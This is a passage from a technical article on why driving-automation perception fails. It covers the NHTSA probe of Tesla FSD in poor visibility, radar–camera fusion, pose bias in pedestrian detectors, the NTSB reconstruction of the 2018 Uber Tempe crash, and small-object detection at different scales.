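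However, raw readings are the same for all surfaces bright enough to saturate the pixel. In the truck example at normal exposure, the raw reading is 10,000 for both the truck and the sky. Raw data also still contains the noise from stray light. To eliminate the effect of glare, Tesla would need a sensor and an exposure that keep the important parts of the scene below the saturation limit, and a network trained to use the resulting data.

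In its July letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of photon counting, test results in reduced visibility, and a list of the hardware and software versions that use it. For each crash, Tesla has to state whether the car had photon counting and whether it would have improved detection. The agency also wants the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, as Tesla claims, the distances in glare and in clear conditions should be about the same.

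NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train, validate and test two versions of its degradation system, and how many true and false alarms each version produced. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this increased the number of missed detections.

### The dispute over radar and lidar

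Musk argues that adding radar makes a car less safe because it adds more noise than useful information. Musk wrote in messages published in 2025 by Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that high-definition radars were already available, and says Musk did not respond to this. Electrek has long criticised Tesla's choice of sensors.

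Ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly, so a metal sign beside the road may register as an object in the car's lane, and an overhead bridge may register as a stopped vehicle. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on. The car can brake needlessly if it relies on the radar, or crash if it relies on the camera.

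A calculation shows when adding radar to a camera helps. Suppose both sensors estimate the sideways position of the vehicle ahead. The typical error is 0.8 metres for the radar and 0.2 metres for the camera, but glare raises the camera's error to 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared error. The table gives the typical error of the combined estimate.

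| Method | Clear view | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.20 m | 2.00 m |
| Radar alone | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| Plain average of the two | 0.41 m | 1.08 m |
| Weights set for a clear view | 0.19 m | 1.88 m |
| Weights adjusted to the conditions | 0.19 m | 0.74 m |

Musk's argument holds in a clear view if the camera and radar readings are simply averaged, because adding radar then doubles the error. With suitable weights, radar barely changes the result in a clear view but cuts the error by almost two thirds in glare. To choose those weights, the software must reliably detect when glare has impaired the camera. If it keeps using the clear-view weights in glare, the radar hardly helps. In the IIHS night tests, vehicles with a camera and radar did not always outperform those with cameras alone.

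Radar would be most useful for the failures that NHTSA describes, because sunlight does not blind it, its radio waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and vehicles reflect them strongly. But some systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so they could miss a stopped car. Pedestrians also reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do.

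Lidar emits its own light in a narrow band of wavelengths, so a filter can block most sunlight. It locates objects far more precisely than ordinary radar, but fog and dust scatter its pulses. It would therefore help more with glare than with fog or dust.

Musk has also defended cameras by comparing them with people. In a post included in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets". Jalopnik replies that radar can detect obstacles beyond visual range. The comparison is also incomplete because a driver can reduce glare by lowering the sun visor or moving their head until a pillar blocks the sun, while a fixed camera can do neither.

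In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the test records and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek has not seen the contents, but expects from the title that the document shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss.

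### Late answers and confidential records

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the design of the alerts.

The public may never see much of this material. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists.

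A federal judge accepted part of Tesla's reasoning in a separate case, which the Washington Post brought to obtain vehicle safety records. The judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the version information, outsiders cannot compare crashes before and after an update.

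By early December 2026, NHTSA had neither announced a recall in this case nor published a final finding on whether FSD has a defect.

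## Pedestrians in different poses: a 2025 audit and the Tempe crash

A detector can miss a pedestrian in full view and good light if the person's outline differs from those it learned. In September 2025, researchers measured how much miss rates depend on pose across almost 195,000 pedestrians from European streets. A wrong class label can also be dangerous. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

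### How pose changes the image

An adult might measure 45 centimetres across the shoulders but 25 from front to back. At 20 metres, in the 60-degree camera described earlier, that person appears about 37 pixels wide from the front and 21 from the side. In the side view, the body hides the far arm and eye, and the legs form a wide triangle in mid-stride but merge into one shape when the person stands still. A bicycle 1.7 metres long makes the combined outline about as wide as it is tall.

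No training set can cover every combination of pose and viewing angle. Dividing a full turn into steps of 10 degrees gives 36 views of an upright person. If each shoulder, elbow, hip and knee can take three positions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 poses, or about 236,000 combinations of pose and view. Many of these look alike, so a detector can learn from far fewer. But ordinary street images mostly show people standing or walking, so rarer poses such as crouching have little influence on training.

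### The audit of eight detectors

Earlier audits had compared groups by age, gender and skin tone, and found, for example, that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* extended this to pose. The researchers used EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a collection of street images from 31 cities in 12 countries. Its 34,720 training and validation images contain 194,909 pedestrians who are taller than 60 pixels and have pose labels. The labels mark 17 points on each body, whether each point is visible, and which way the person faces. From these, software sorted the pedestrians in three ways:

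- **Legs:** 38.9% had their legs together, with both knees nearly straight. The others had their legs apart or a knee bent, which usually means walking.
- **Elbows:** 25.3% had at least one elbow bent by 90 degrees or more, for example to hold a phone. The software counted the rest as having straight elbows.
- **View:** the camera saw 38.6% from the front, 31.3% from the side and 30.1% from the back. Each view covers a third of the circle.

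Five of the eight detectors are specialised pedestrian models trained on CityPersons. Two are versions of YOLOv12, a general detector trained on COCO. The last is the smaller YOLOv12 after fine-tuning on CityPersons.

The main measure, equal opportunity difference, is the miss rate of one group minus that of another at the same confidence threshold. If a detector misses 27% of people with their legs together and 20% of the others, the difference is 7 percentage points. The measure leaves out false alarms, such as a box around a litter bin, because they can't be assigned to a pose group.

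With so many pedestrians, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of the size of an effect:

h = 2 × (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. For rates of 27% and 20%, h is 0.17, but for 8% and 1% it is 0.37, because the same 7-point difference is a bigger change when misses are rare. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

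The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, for the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The last column covers only people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total.

| Group with more misses | Compared with | Gap, all people | Gap, taller than 110 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Elbows straight | elbow bent | 4.9 | 5.5 |
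| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Seen from the side | seen from the back | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Seen from the front | seen from the back | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The average h was below 0.2 for every pose comparison, but the gaps still matter. The average miss rate was only 22.5%, so a gap of 6.8 points is almost a third of it. People with their legs together are often waiting at a crossing, and people seen from the side are often walking across the car's path.

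Hidden joints made a larger difference. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for joints in the arms and shoulders and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose.

The averages conceal large differences between detectors. The next table uses the same threshold, and all the gaps are again in percentage points.

| Detector | Miss rate | Side minus front | Side minus back | Left ankle hidden minus visible |
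|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | −0.7 | 2.8 | 32.9 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 0.4 | 3.7 | 32.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned | 22.9% | 4.0 | 7.9 | 20.9 |
| CSP | 25.1% | 6.7 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 5.5 | 9.8 | 28.7 |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 5.0 | 9.2 | 31.8 |

Cascade R-CNN had the smallest gaps, partly because it missed few people. But relative to its miss rate, its gap between side and back views was slightly larger than CSP's.

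The two YOLOv12 models trained only on COCO missed people seen from the side about as often as people seen from the front. Fine-tuning on CityPersons raised the smaller model's gap between these miss rates from 0.4 to 4.0 points, so the training images probably cause part of the difficulty with side views. Many people filmed from a car are walking along the pavement, towards or away from the camera, so the training images may include too few side views.

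### Whether size or occlusion explains the gaps

Among figures above a 110-pixel cut-off, the gap for people with their legs together hardly changed, and both side-view gaps grew. The first gap should have shrunk if detectors missed these people only because they were farther away. A single cut-off is a coarse test, since heights still vary above it, but the results don't suggest that size causes the gaps.

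How rare a pose is does not predict the gaps well either. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in the test images, yet detectors miss people with straight elbows more often. Side and back views are about equally common, but the gap between them is larger than between any other two views. The training images may have a different mix of poses, however.

The width of a person's outline might explain more. Legs together, straight arms and a side view all tend to make the outline narrower, so it covers fewer pixels and looks more like a post. The researchers did not test this, and width cannot explain why detectors missed people facing the camera more often than people facing away, because their outlines are nearly the same.

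Occlusion is harder to rule out, because the researchers did not hold it constant when they compared poses. Hidden legs raise the miss rate by about 21 points, so they could produce the whole 6.8-point leg gap if they were 32 percentage points more common among people with their legs together. On average, 39% of the labelled points are hidden. If that figure also holds for legs, 59% of the people with their legs together would need to have hidden legs, compared with 27% of the others. That is a big difference, but labelling could contribute to it, because annotators have to guess where hidden knees and ankles are and may tend to draw the legs straight.

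The labels also count a point as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so a side view always hides some points. Comparing only people with no object or other person covering them would separate the effect of the view from that of obstacles.

The effect of hidden legs may also come partly from how much of the body is hidden. A parked car that hides an ankle often hides the knees and hips as well, while an eye can be hidden because the person is looking away. When Henriksson and colleagues pasted obstacles over pedestrians, covering the upper body harmed their whole-body detector slightly more than covering the lower body. Legs may therefore be less important to detectors than the audit suggests.

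### Changing one factor at a time

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to isolate pose from other causes of failure. Their benchmark covers ten kinds of rigid object, including cars, buses, bicycles and chairs, but no people. They built it as follows:

1. They took training images from PASCAL3D+, an existing collection that records each object's orientation in three dimensions.
2. They split this collection so that the poses in the pose test did not occur in the training images, and did the same for shapes.
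3. They searched the internet for objects with an unusual pose, shape, texture, context or weather, using search terms such as "motorbike+batman".
4. They discarded images that were unusual in more than one way, and removed training images that looked too similar to the test images.

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the benchmark and added occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants over the objects. It also tested two kinds of data augmentation. Style transfer repaints training images with artistic textures, and PixMix blends them with abstract patterns. The table gives the percentage mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector.

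| Test images | No added augmentation | Style transfer | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training images | 40.6 | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| New pose | 30.4 | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| New shape | 34.9 | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| New texture | 34.6 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| New context | 27.0 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| New weather | 28.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Pasted occlusion | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.5 |

New poses lowered the detector's score by 10.2 points, or a quarter. Both kinds of augmentation slightly raised the score on new poses, but they raised the score on ordinary images by about as much, so the drop due to pose was still 10.3 points with style transfer and 9.6 with PixMix. PixMix cut the drop due to weather from 12.3 points to 7.3.

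Zhao and colleagues write that augmentation slightly reduces performance on new poses. Their 2023 detector results do not show this, but in the 2021 version style transfer lowered the pose score from 62.4% to 61.3%. The effect on pose was small in both versions. The researchers suspect this is because these methods change an object's colours and textures but not its geometry.

An unusual pose lowers a detector's score more when another condition is also unusual. In the 2021 version, which used an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector scored 72.6% on ordinary images, 62.4% on new poses and 50.7% in new weather. If the two effects multiplied, the score on new poses in new weather would be 62.4 × 50.7 ÷ 72.6 = 43.6%, but it was 29.8%. Tests that vary one condition at a time may therefore underestimate how often a detector misses, for example, an overturned motorcycle in fog.

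Replacing the filter-based network with a transformer did not make the detector clearly more robust. Building three-dimensional geometry into the model looked more promising, but only for a different task, estimating which way an object faces. NeMo, a geometric model, was accurate to within 30 degrees in 66.7% of cases on ordinary images and 56.9% on new poses. A standard network's rate fell from 62.4% to 45.2%.

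### Rotated 3D models as tests and training images

Rendering software can draw a 3D model from any direction, including views that photographers rarely capture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used this to search for failures in Inception-v3, an image classifier, and presented the work, *Strike (with) a Pose*, at a conference in 2019. They placed 30 detailed models of vehicles and other objects from traffic scenes in random positions and orientations, then ran the classifier on the rendered images.

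The classifier named 83% of the objects correctly in common upright views. For the median object, it was right in only 3% of random poses. Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a correctly classified pose could change the classifier's answer.

The researchers then tested whether the same poses also caused errors in YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images. They used 13 objects that it recognised well:

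| Images | Correct YOLOv3 results |
|---|---|
| Upright views from all sides | 93.8% |
| Random poses that the classifier got right | 81.0% |
| Random poses that the classifier got wrong | 24.5% |

For the school bus, YOLOv3 was right in only 4 of 1,350 poses that the classifier had got wrong. These figures overstate the danger on an ordinary road because the researchers had selected poses that already fooled one network, and many of them, such as a bus floating upside down, hardly ever occur. The search also varied the distance to the camera, so size may have caused some of the failures. But vehicles end up on their sides after crashes, and the cars behind need to detect them.

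The same software can produce training images with exact labels. At 10-degree steps, a vehicle on its wheels needs only 36 views, while one that can also lie on its side or roof needs about 15,000, all of which can be rendered.

Alcorn and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an older classifier, by adding misclassified poses of their 30 object models to its training images. Its error rate on random poses of those 30 fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other models of the same kinds of object, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. AlexNet had mostly learned what those particular models look like from unusual angles, and little of this carried over to another bus or taxi. A developer would therefore need many different models, since more views of the same few would add little. The researchers did not train a detector this way.

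*Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) describes a similar method for pedestrians in rare and dangerous situations, such as children playing in the street or people using skateboards in unexpected ways. A game engine generated many scenes, and a classifier selected the most realistic ones for training. The researchers also used these images to rank detectors, because real photographs of such situations are scarce.

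Real images avoid the difference in appearance between renderings and photographs, but adding them can narrow one gap and widen another. In the 2025 audit, fine-tuning YOLOv12-S on CityPersons reduced its leg gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a confidence threshold of 0.75, but increased the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points. CityPersons is a general collection, so this result does not show what a detector would gain from images chosen for their rare poses. A developer who adds such images would need to measure the miss rate for each pose separately, because the overall rate could improve while the rate for one pose gets worse.

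### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling at about 45 mph on North Mill Avenue in Tempe. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle on her left. The car approached from her right, so its sensors faced her right side, with the bicycle on the far side of her body. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

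NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The system combined data from a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. It first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and it continued to track her until the crash. Her classification and predicted path kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
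|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
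| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored those earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. None of these predictions had her walking across the road.

The system could have predicted her path better from her earlier positions. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the system had tracked her for 1.4 seconds, during which she moved more than 2 metres sideways. Extending that movement in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane, however the system classified her.

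The car was then about 80 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and required it to build up over at least 1.4 seconds. Even with these limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of the software recognising the emergency, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 24 mph.

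Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a television show and looked up only about a second before impact. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to the pedestrian's pose.

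The investigators linked the software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian to her jaywalking, which Uber's design did not consider. They did not test whether her side view or the bicycle caused the changes in classification. The combined shape of a person and a bicycle could plausibly match several classes in turn. Darkness is a less likely cause, because most of the classifications came from the lidar, not the cameras.

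After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Keeping the earlier positions would help even when the classification is wrong, because the software can then predict the path of a person whose pose or belongings match nothing in its training images.

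## Distant and very close objects: the effect of scale

A pedestrian in full view, in good light and in an ordinary pose can still be too small in the image for a detector to find. An object can also be too large, when a robot comes so close that only part of it fits in the image. More pixels and more computing time help detectors find distant objects, up to a point.

### How tall a person is in pixels

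If a camera's focal length is given in pixels, an object's height in the image is:

pixel height = focal length × real height ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 60 metres away appears 34 pixels tall, and a 1.1-metre child at the same distance appears 22 pixels tall. This focal length gives a 77-degree field of view in an image 1,920 pixels wide, compared with 60 degrees for the camera in the earlier examples.

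The table shows how tall each person appears at the car's stopping distance. It assumes a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 7.8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a slippery one.

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 18 m | 114 pixels | 74 pixels |
| 50 km/h, slippery | 30 m | 69 pixels | 44 pixels |
| 80 km/h, dry | 41 m | 50 pixels | 33 pixels |
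| 80 km/h, slippery | 71 m | 29 pixels | 19 pixels |

A detector has to find people before they reach these sizes, because a car that starts to react any later cannot stop in time. At 80 km/h on a dry road, a car that first detects the adult at 60 metres has 0.9 seconds to spare.

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, applied the same formula to thermal driving images from the Grenoble area in France. At 50 metres, an adult appears 28.8 pixels tall in one of their cameras and a one-metre child 16.5. They chose 50 metres because a car needs about that distance to stop from 100 km/h if it reacts almost instantly. That speed makes the test stricter than the US braking standard, which covers pedestrians only up to 45 mph (72 km/h). More than 35% of the people labelled in their images are at most 29 pixels tall.

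The detector may also receive a smaller image than the camera recorded. If software shrinks an image from 1,920 pixels wide to the 640 that YOLO26 uses, the adult at 60 metres goes from 34 pixels to 11 and the child from 22 to 7.

### Why small objects are hard to detect

The detector's layers reduce the resolution further. In its coarsest feature map, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so an adult 34 pixels tall and about 14 wide is roughly one cell tall, and more than half of that cell is background. In the finest map, with 8 pixels per cell, the same person is about four cells tall and two wide. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) warns that repeated reduction can almost wipe out the weak signal from a small object before the last layers make a prediction.

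A position error of a few pixels also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a predicted box is 4 pixels too far to one side, its IoU with the true box is 0.6 for a box 16 pixels wide and 0.95 for one 160 pixels wide. COCO averages precision over ten IoU thresholds, of which the small box meets three and the large box meets all ten.

The difference affects a car's driving less than it affects the score. With the 1,200-pixel focal length, 4 pixels correspond to 20 centimetres at 60 metres, an error that would rarely change the decision to brake. AP for small objects is therefore low partly because of strict scoring of people the detector did find.

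The same sensitivity can affect training. Many detectors learn from preset boxes that overlap a labelled object by more than a set amount. Few boxes overlap a small object that much, so small objects give the detector fewer examples to learn from.

### Matching object sizes in training and use

In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) investigated which training images best prepare a detector for small objects. They first tested classification, shrinking photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels across and then enlarging them to the 224 pixels that a standard network takes as input. Accuracy fell as the shrunken size decreased. Fine-tuning the network on these blurry images worked better than training a special network for small images.

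They then trained five versions of R-FCN, a two-stage detector, on COCO photographs, which are typically 480 × 640 pixels. They tested each version on photographs enlarged to 1,400 × 2,000 pixels and scored only objects originally smaller than 32 × 32 pixels.

| Size of training images | Objects used in training | AP for small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 × 2,000 | under 80 pixels in the original | 16.4 |
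| 800 × 1,200 | all | 19.6 |
| 1,400 × 2,000 | all | 19.9 |
| Three sizes, chosen at random | all | 19.5 |
| Three sizes | only those of suitable size in each image (SNIP) | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution improved the result by only 0.3 points. Singh and Davis explain that enlarging the photographs made big objects too large for the network to classify well. Leaving those objects out of training made the result worse, because the detector lost about 30% of its examples and their variety of appearance and pose.

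The fourth row shows the result of using a form of scale jitter, which randomly resizes training images so that each object appears at several sizes. It did not help here. Some of the resized objects were extremely large or small, and Singh and Davis argue that these hurt the detector's performance.

Their own method, Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids (SNIP), removes the extremes but keeps every object. An image pyramid is a set of copies of one image at different resolutions. During training, the detector learns from an object only in the copies where its size is suitable:

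- **1,400 × 2,000 pixels:** objects up to 80 pixels in the original photograph
- **800 × 1,200 pixels:** objects from 40 to 160 pixels
- **480 × 800 pixels:** objects over 120 pixels

A 60-pixel object counts in the first two copies, where it measures about 175 and 100 pixels. In use, the detector runs on all three copies, keeps only the boxes of suitable size from each, and merges them with a variant of NMS.

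SNIP also raised the AP for large objects, from 47.3 with scale jitter to 50.1. However, much of the gain for small objects came from enlarging the test images. Running an ordinary detector on three copies of each image instead of one raised its small-object AP from 16.3 to 19.5, and SNIP training added another 1.9 points.

The method also improved the detector's region proposals. The share of objects under 25 pixels covered by at least one of 900 proposals rose from 68.1% to 74.4%. The second stage cannot detect the remaining quarter because it processes only the proposed regions.

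SNIP was far too slow for a car. With a larger network, it took 0.9 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time, long enough for a car at 80 km/h to travel 20 metres. A later version, described in *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021), is faster because it uses high resolution only where small objects are likely.

The benefit of restricting object sizes may also depend on what the detector was trained on beforehand. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, tried a similar restriction with newer detectors and found no gain. Their detectors had already been trained on COCO, whereas Singh and Davis started with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The median object spans 55% of the image in ImageNet and 11% in COCO, so Becker and colleagues' detectors may have had less of a size difference to overcome.

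### Feature pyramids, larger images and tiles

A feature pyramid enlarges the coarse feature map from the last layers and combines it with finer maps from earlier layers, so the cells in the fine maps hold information about whole objects as well as local edges. This takes much less computation than an image pyramid because the network processes the image only once.

Singh and Davis doubt that feature pyramids can replace image pyramids for very small objects. Even when the image is enlarged to twice its size, a 25-pixel object covers less than two cells of the coarsest feature map in each direction, so that map has little useful information to pass on. They reached an overall AP of 44.4 without a feature pyramid, but they did not compare the two methods on an otherwise identical detector.

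A more direct remedy is to give the detector a larger image, either whole or in tiles. Tiling has three steps:

1. Cut the image into overlapping tiles.
2. Run the detector on each tile.
3. Move the boxes back to their places in the full image and merge duplicates.

An object that crosses the edge of a tile can produce two boxes, one around the whole object and one around a fragment. If their IoU is below the NMS threshold, both remain and one becomes a false alarm.

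Becker and colleagues point out that most tests of tiling compared it with running the detector on a shrunken image, so the gain could come from the higher resolution alone. They separated the two effects on VisDrone, a collection of drone images typically about 1,360 pixels long. For the small detector YOLOv10s, adding tiles to a 1,280-pixel image raised the AP from 33.7 to 35.0. Training and running it on whole images enlarged to 2,048 pixels raised the AP to 38.5. The next table compares the computing resources needed to go further, measured on an RTX 5090 graphics card.

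| Input to YOLOv10s | AP | Billion operations | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 2,048 pixels | 38.5 | 128 | 10 ms |
| Whole image, 2,560 pixels | 39.5 | 203 | 14 ms |
| Whole image, 3,072 pixels (trained at 2,560) | 39.6 | 298 | 21 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, standard merging | 38.9 | 562 | 51 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, improved merging | 40.7 | 562 | 77 ms |

Enlarging a 1,360-pixel image to 2,048 pixels adds no information about the scene, so the gain suggests that the network had been discarding useful detail, a fault developers can correct. The gain levels off at larger sizes, and going from 2,560 to 3,072 pixels added almost nothing.

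Using a larger model was less efficient than increasing the input resolution. YOLOv10m at 1,280 pixels needed slightly more computation than YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels but scored 1.7 points lower.

The improved merging method, SCAHI, combines the network's predictions from all the tiles before choosing the final boxes, and gives little weight to predictions near the edge of a tile. The researchers refined its settings after seeing the VisDrone results, so those results may favour it. On separate test images, it still scored 1.3 points higher than detection on the whole image at 2,560 pixels.

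Tiles helped more on DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide. The graphics card didn't have enough memory to train on whole images at more than 2,048 pixels. Tiles with the new merging method beat whole images at 2,048 pixels by 4.3 to 5.6 points, counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct. For YOLOv10s, tiling raised the time per image from 28 to 134 milliseconds. A car with several cameras and a slower processor would have difficulty keeping up. Where speed matters, Becker and colleagues recommend a single pass at the highest trainable resolution.

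They also found that recall depended on an object's size in the network's input, whether that size came from a larger image or from a tile. The detectors found almost no objects smaller than about 6 pixels. If they measured size here as the square root of width times height, as they did elsewhere in their paper, the adult at 60 metres measures about 7 pixels in an image shrunk to 640 pixels wide, and the child about 5.

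By a simple estimate, making the detector's input 25% wider and taller lets it find the same person up to 25% farther away, if the camera recorded enough detail. The larger input has 56% more pixels and needs about 56% more computation.

### Current results on traffic images

Cheng and colleagues built SODA-D to measure small-object detection in traffic. Its 24,828 images average 3,407 × 2,470 pixels and contain 278,433 labelled objects in nine classes, including people, vehicles, bicycles and traffic signs. *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) explains that the benchmark reports results for four size ranges, the smallest under 12 pixels and the largest 32–45. By the square-root measure, the adult at 60 metres is 22 pixels and the child 14.

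The highest score for a new detector comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Spectrum-Aware Feature Disentangled Network for Small Object Detection*. Their model, SFDNet, separates coarse and fine patterns in the feature maps and suppresses background in each. The table compares the best version of SFDNet with four older detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Detector | AP, all sizes | Under 12 pixels | 12–20 | 20–32 | 32–45 | Billion operations |
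|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 19.2 | 6.3 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 34.2 | 739 |
| YOLOX | 26.7 | 13.6 | 25.1 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 48 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.9 | 13.9 | 25.6 | 34.3 | 43.2 | 292 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31.2 | 14.1 | 27.5 | 37.1 | 46.9 | 320 |
| SFDNet | 34.2 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 50.4 | not reported |

SFDNet's AP is three times as high for the largest objects as for the smallest, and even the largest measure only 45 pixels. Guo and colleagues call its overall score the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Cascade R-CNN, with which Cheng and colleagues had already reached 34.3 by using a newer feature-extraction network, ConvNeXt-T. With the older ResNet-50, SFDNet scored 31.3, almost the same as Cascade R-CNN. Another recent detector, *DyFrDet* (2026), also reports 31.3. Several years of specialised designs have therefore brought little progress on this benchmark.

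Redesigned feature pyramids also had mixed results. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, HS-FPN scored 29.6 and CFPT scored 27.5, while the much older Faster R-CNN scored 28.9.

Reaching these scores also takes a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues cut each image into overlapping patches of 800 × 800 pixels, at least 20 for an average image, and enlarged them to 1,200 × 1,200. The operation counts in the table appear to be for one patch, so Faster R-CNN would need about 6 trillion operations per image, roughly 30 times as many as YOLOv10s at 2,560 pixels. Guo and colleagues give no processing times for SFDNet.

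The gap between sizes was even wider in a 2026 competition to detect traffic objects across different cities. On the leaderboard in *DRAFE* (Agbobli et al., 2026), the winning team has an AP of 61.1 for large objects, 30.4 for medium ones and 9.2 for small ones. The entrants note that their own results do not show whether wrong classes or badly placed boxes caused the low score for small objects.

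Too few pixels may not be the main reason detectors miss small objects. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects in the drone images, recall fell by only 3 percentage points. Recall for objects that were originally small was 9 points lower than for these reduced objects, although both appeared at the same size. The researchers attribute the difference to occlusion and crowding, which a sharper camera would not remove. The results may differ for people seen from a car, because its camera views a crowd from ground level rather than from above.

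Adding lidar could make detection less dependent on distance. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance was more strongly linked to poor pedestrian detection for camera-based detectors than for lidar-based ones.

### When an object fills the image

With the 1,200-pixel focal length and an image 1,080 pixels high, a chair 0.9 metres tall takes up a third of the image's height at 3 metres and all of it at 1 metre. At 0.3 metres, the chair's projection would be more than three times as high as the image.

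Choi, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *An Objectness Score for Accurate and Fast Detection during Navigation*, showed that the detector Mask R-CNN can mislabel an object at close range. As a simulated robot approached a chair, the detector labelled it correctly at 3 metres, but returned "traffic light" at 1 metre and "television" and "umbrella" at 0.3 metres.

Raising the confidence threshold would not have solved the problem. In one image, the detector labelled the upper part of the chair "traffic light" with a confidence of 0.973. In another, it labelled the chair correctly with a confidence of only 0.724, so a higher threshold would have removed the correct label first.

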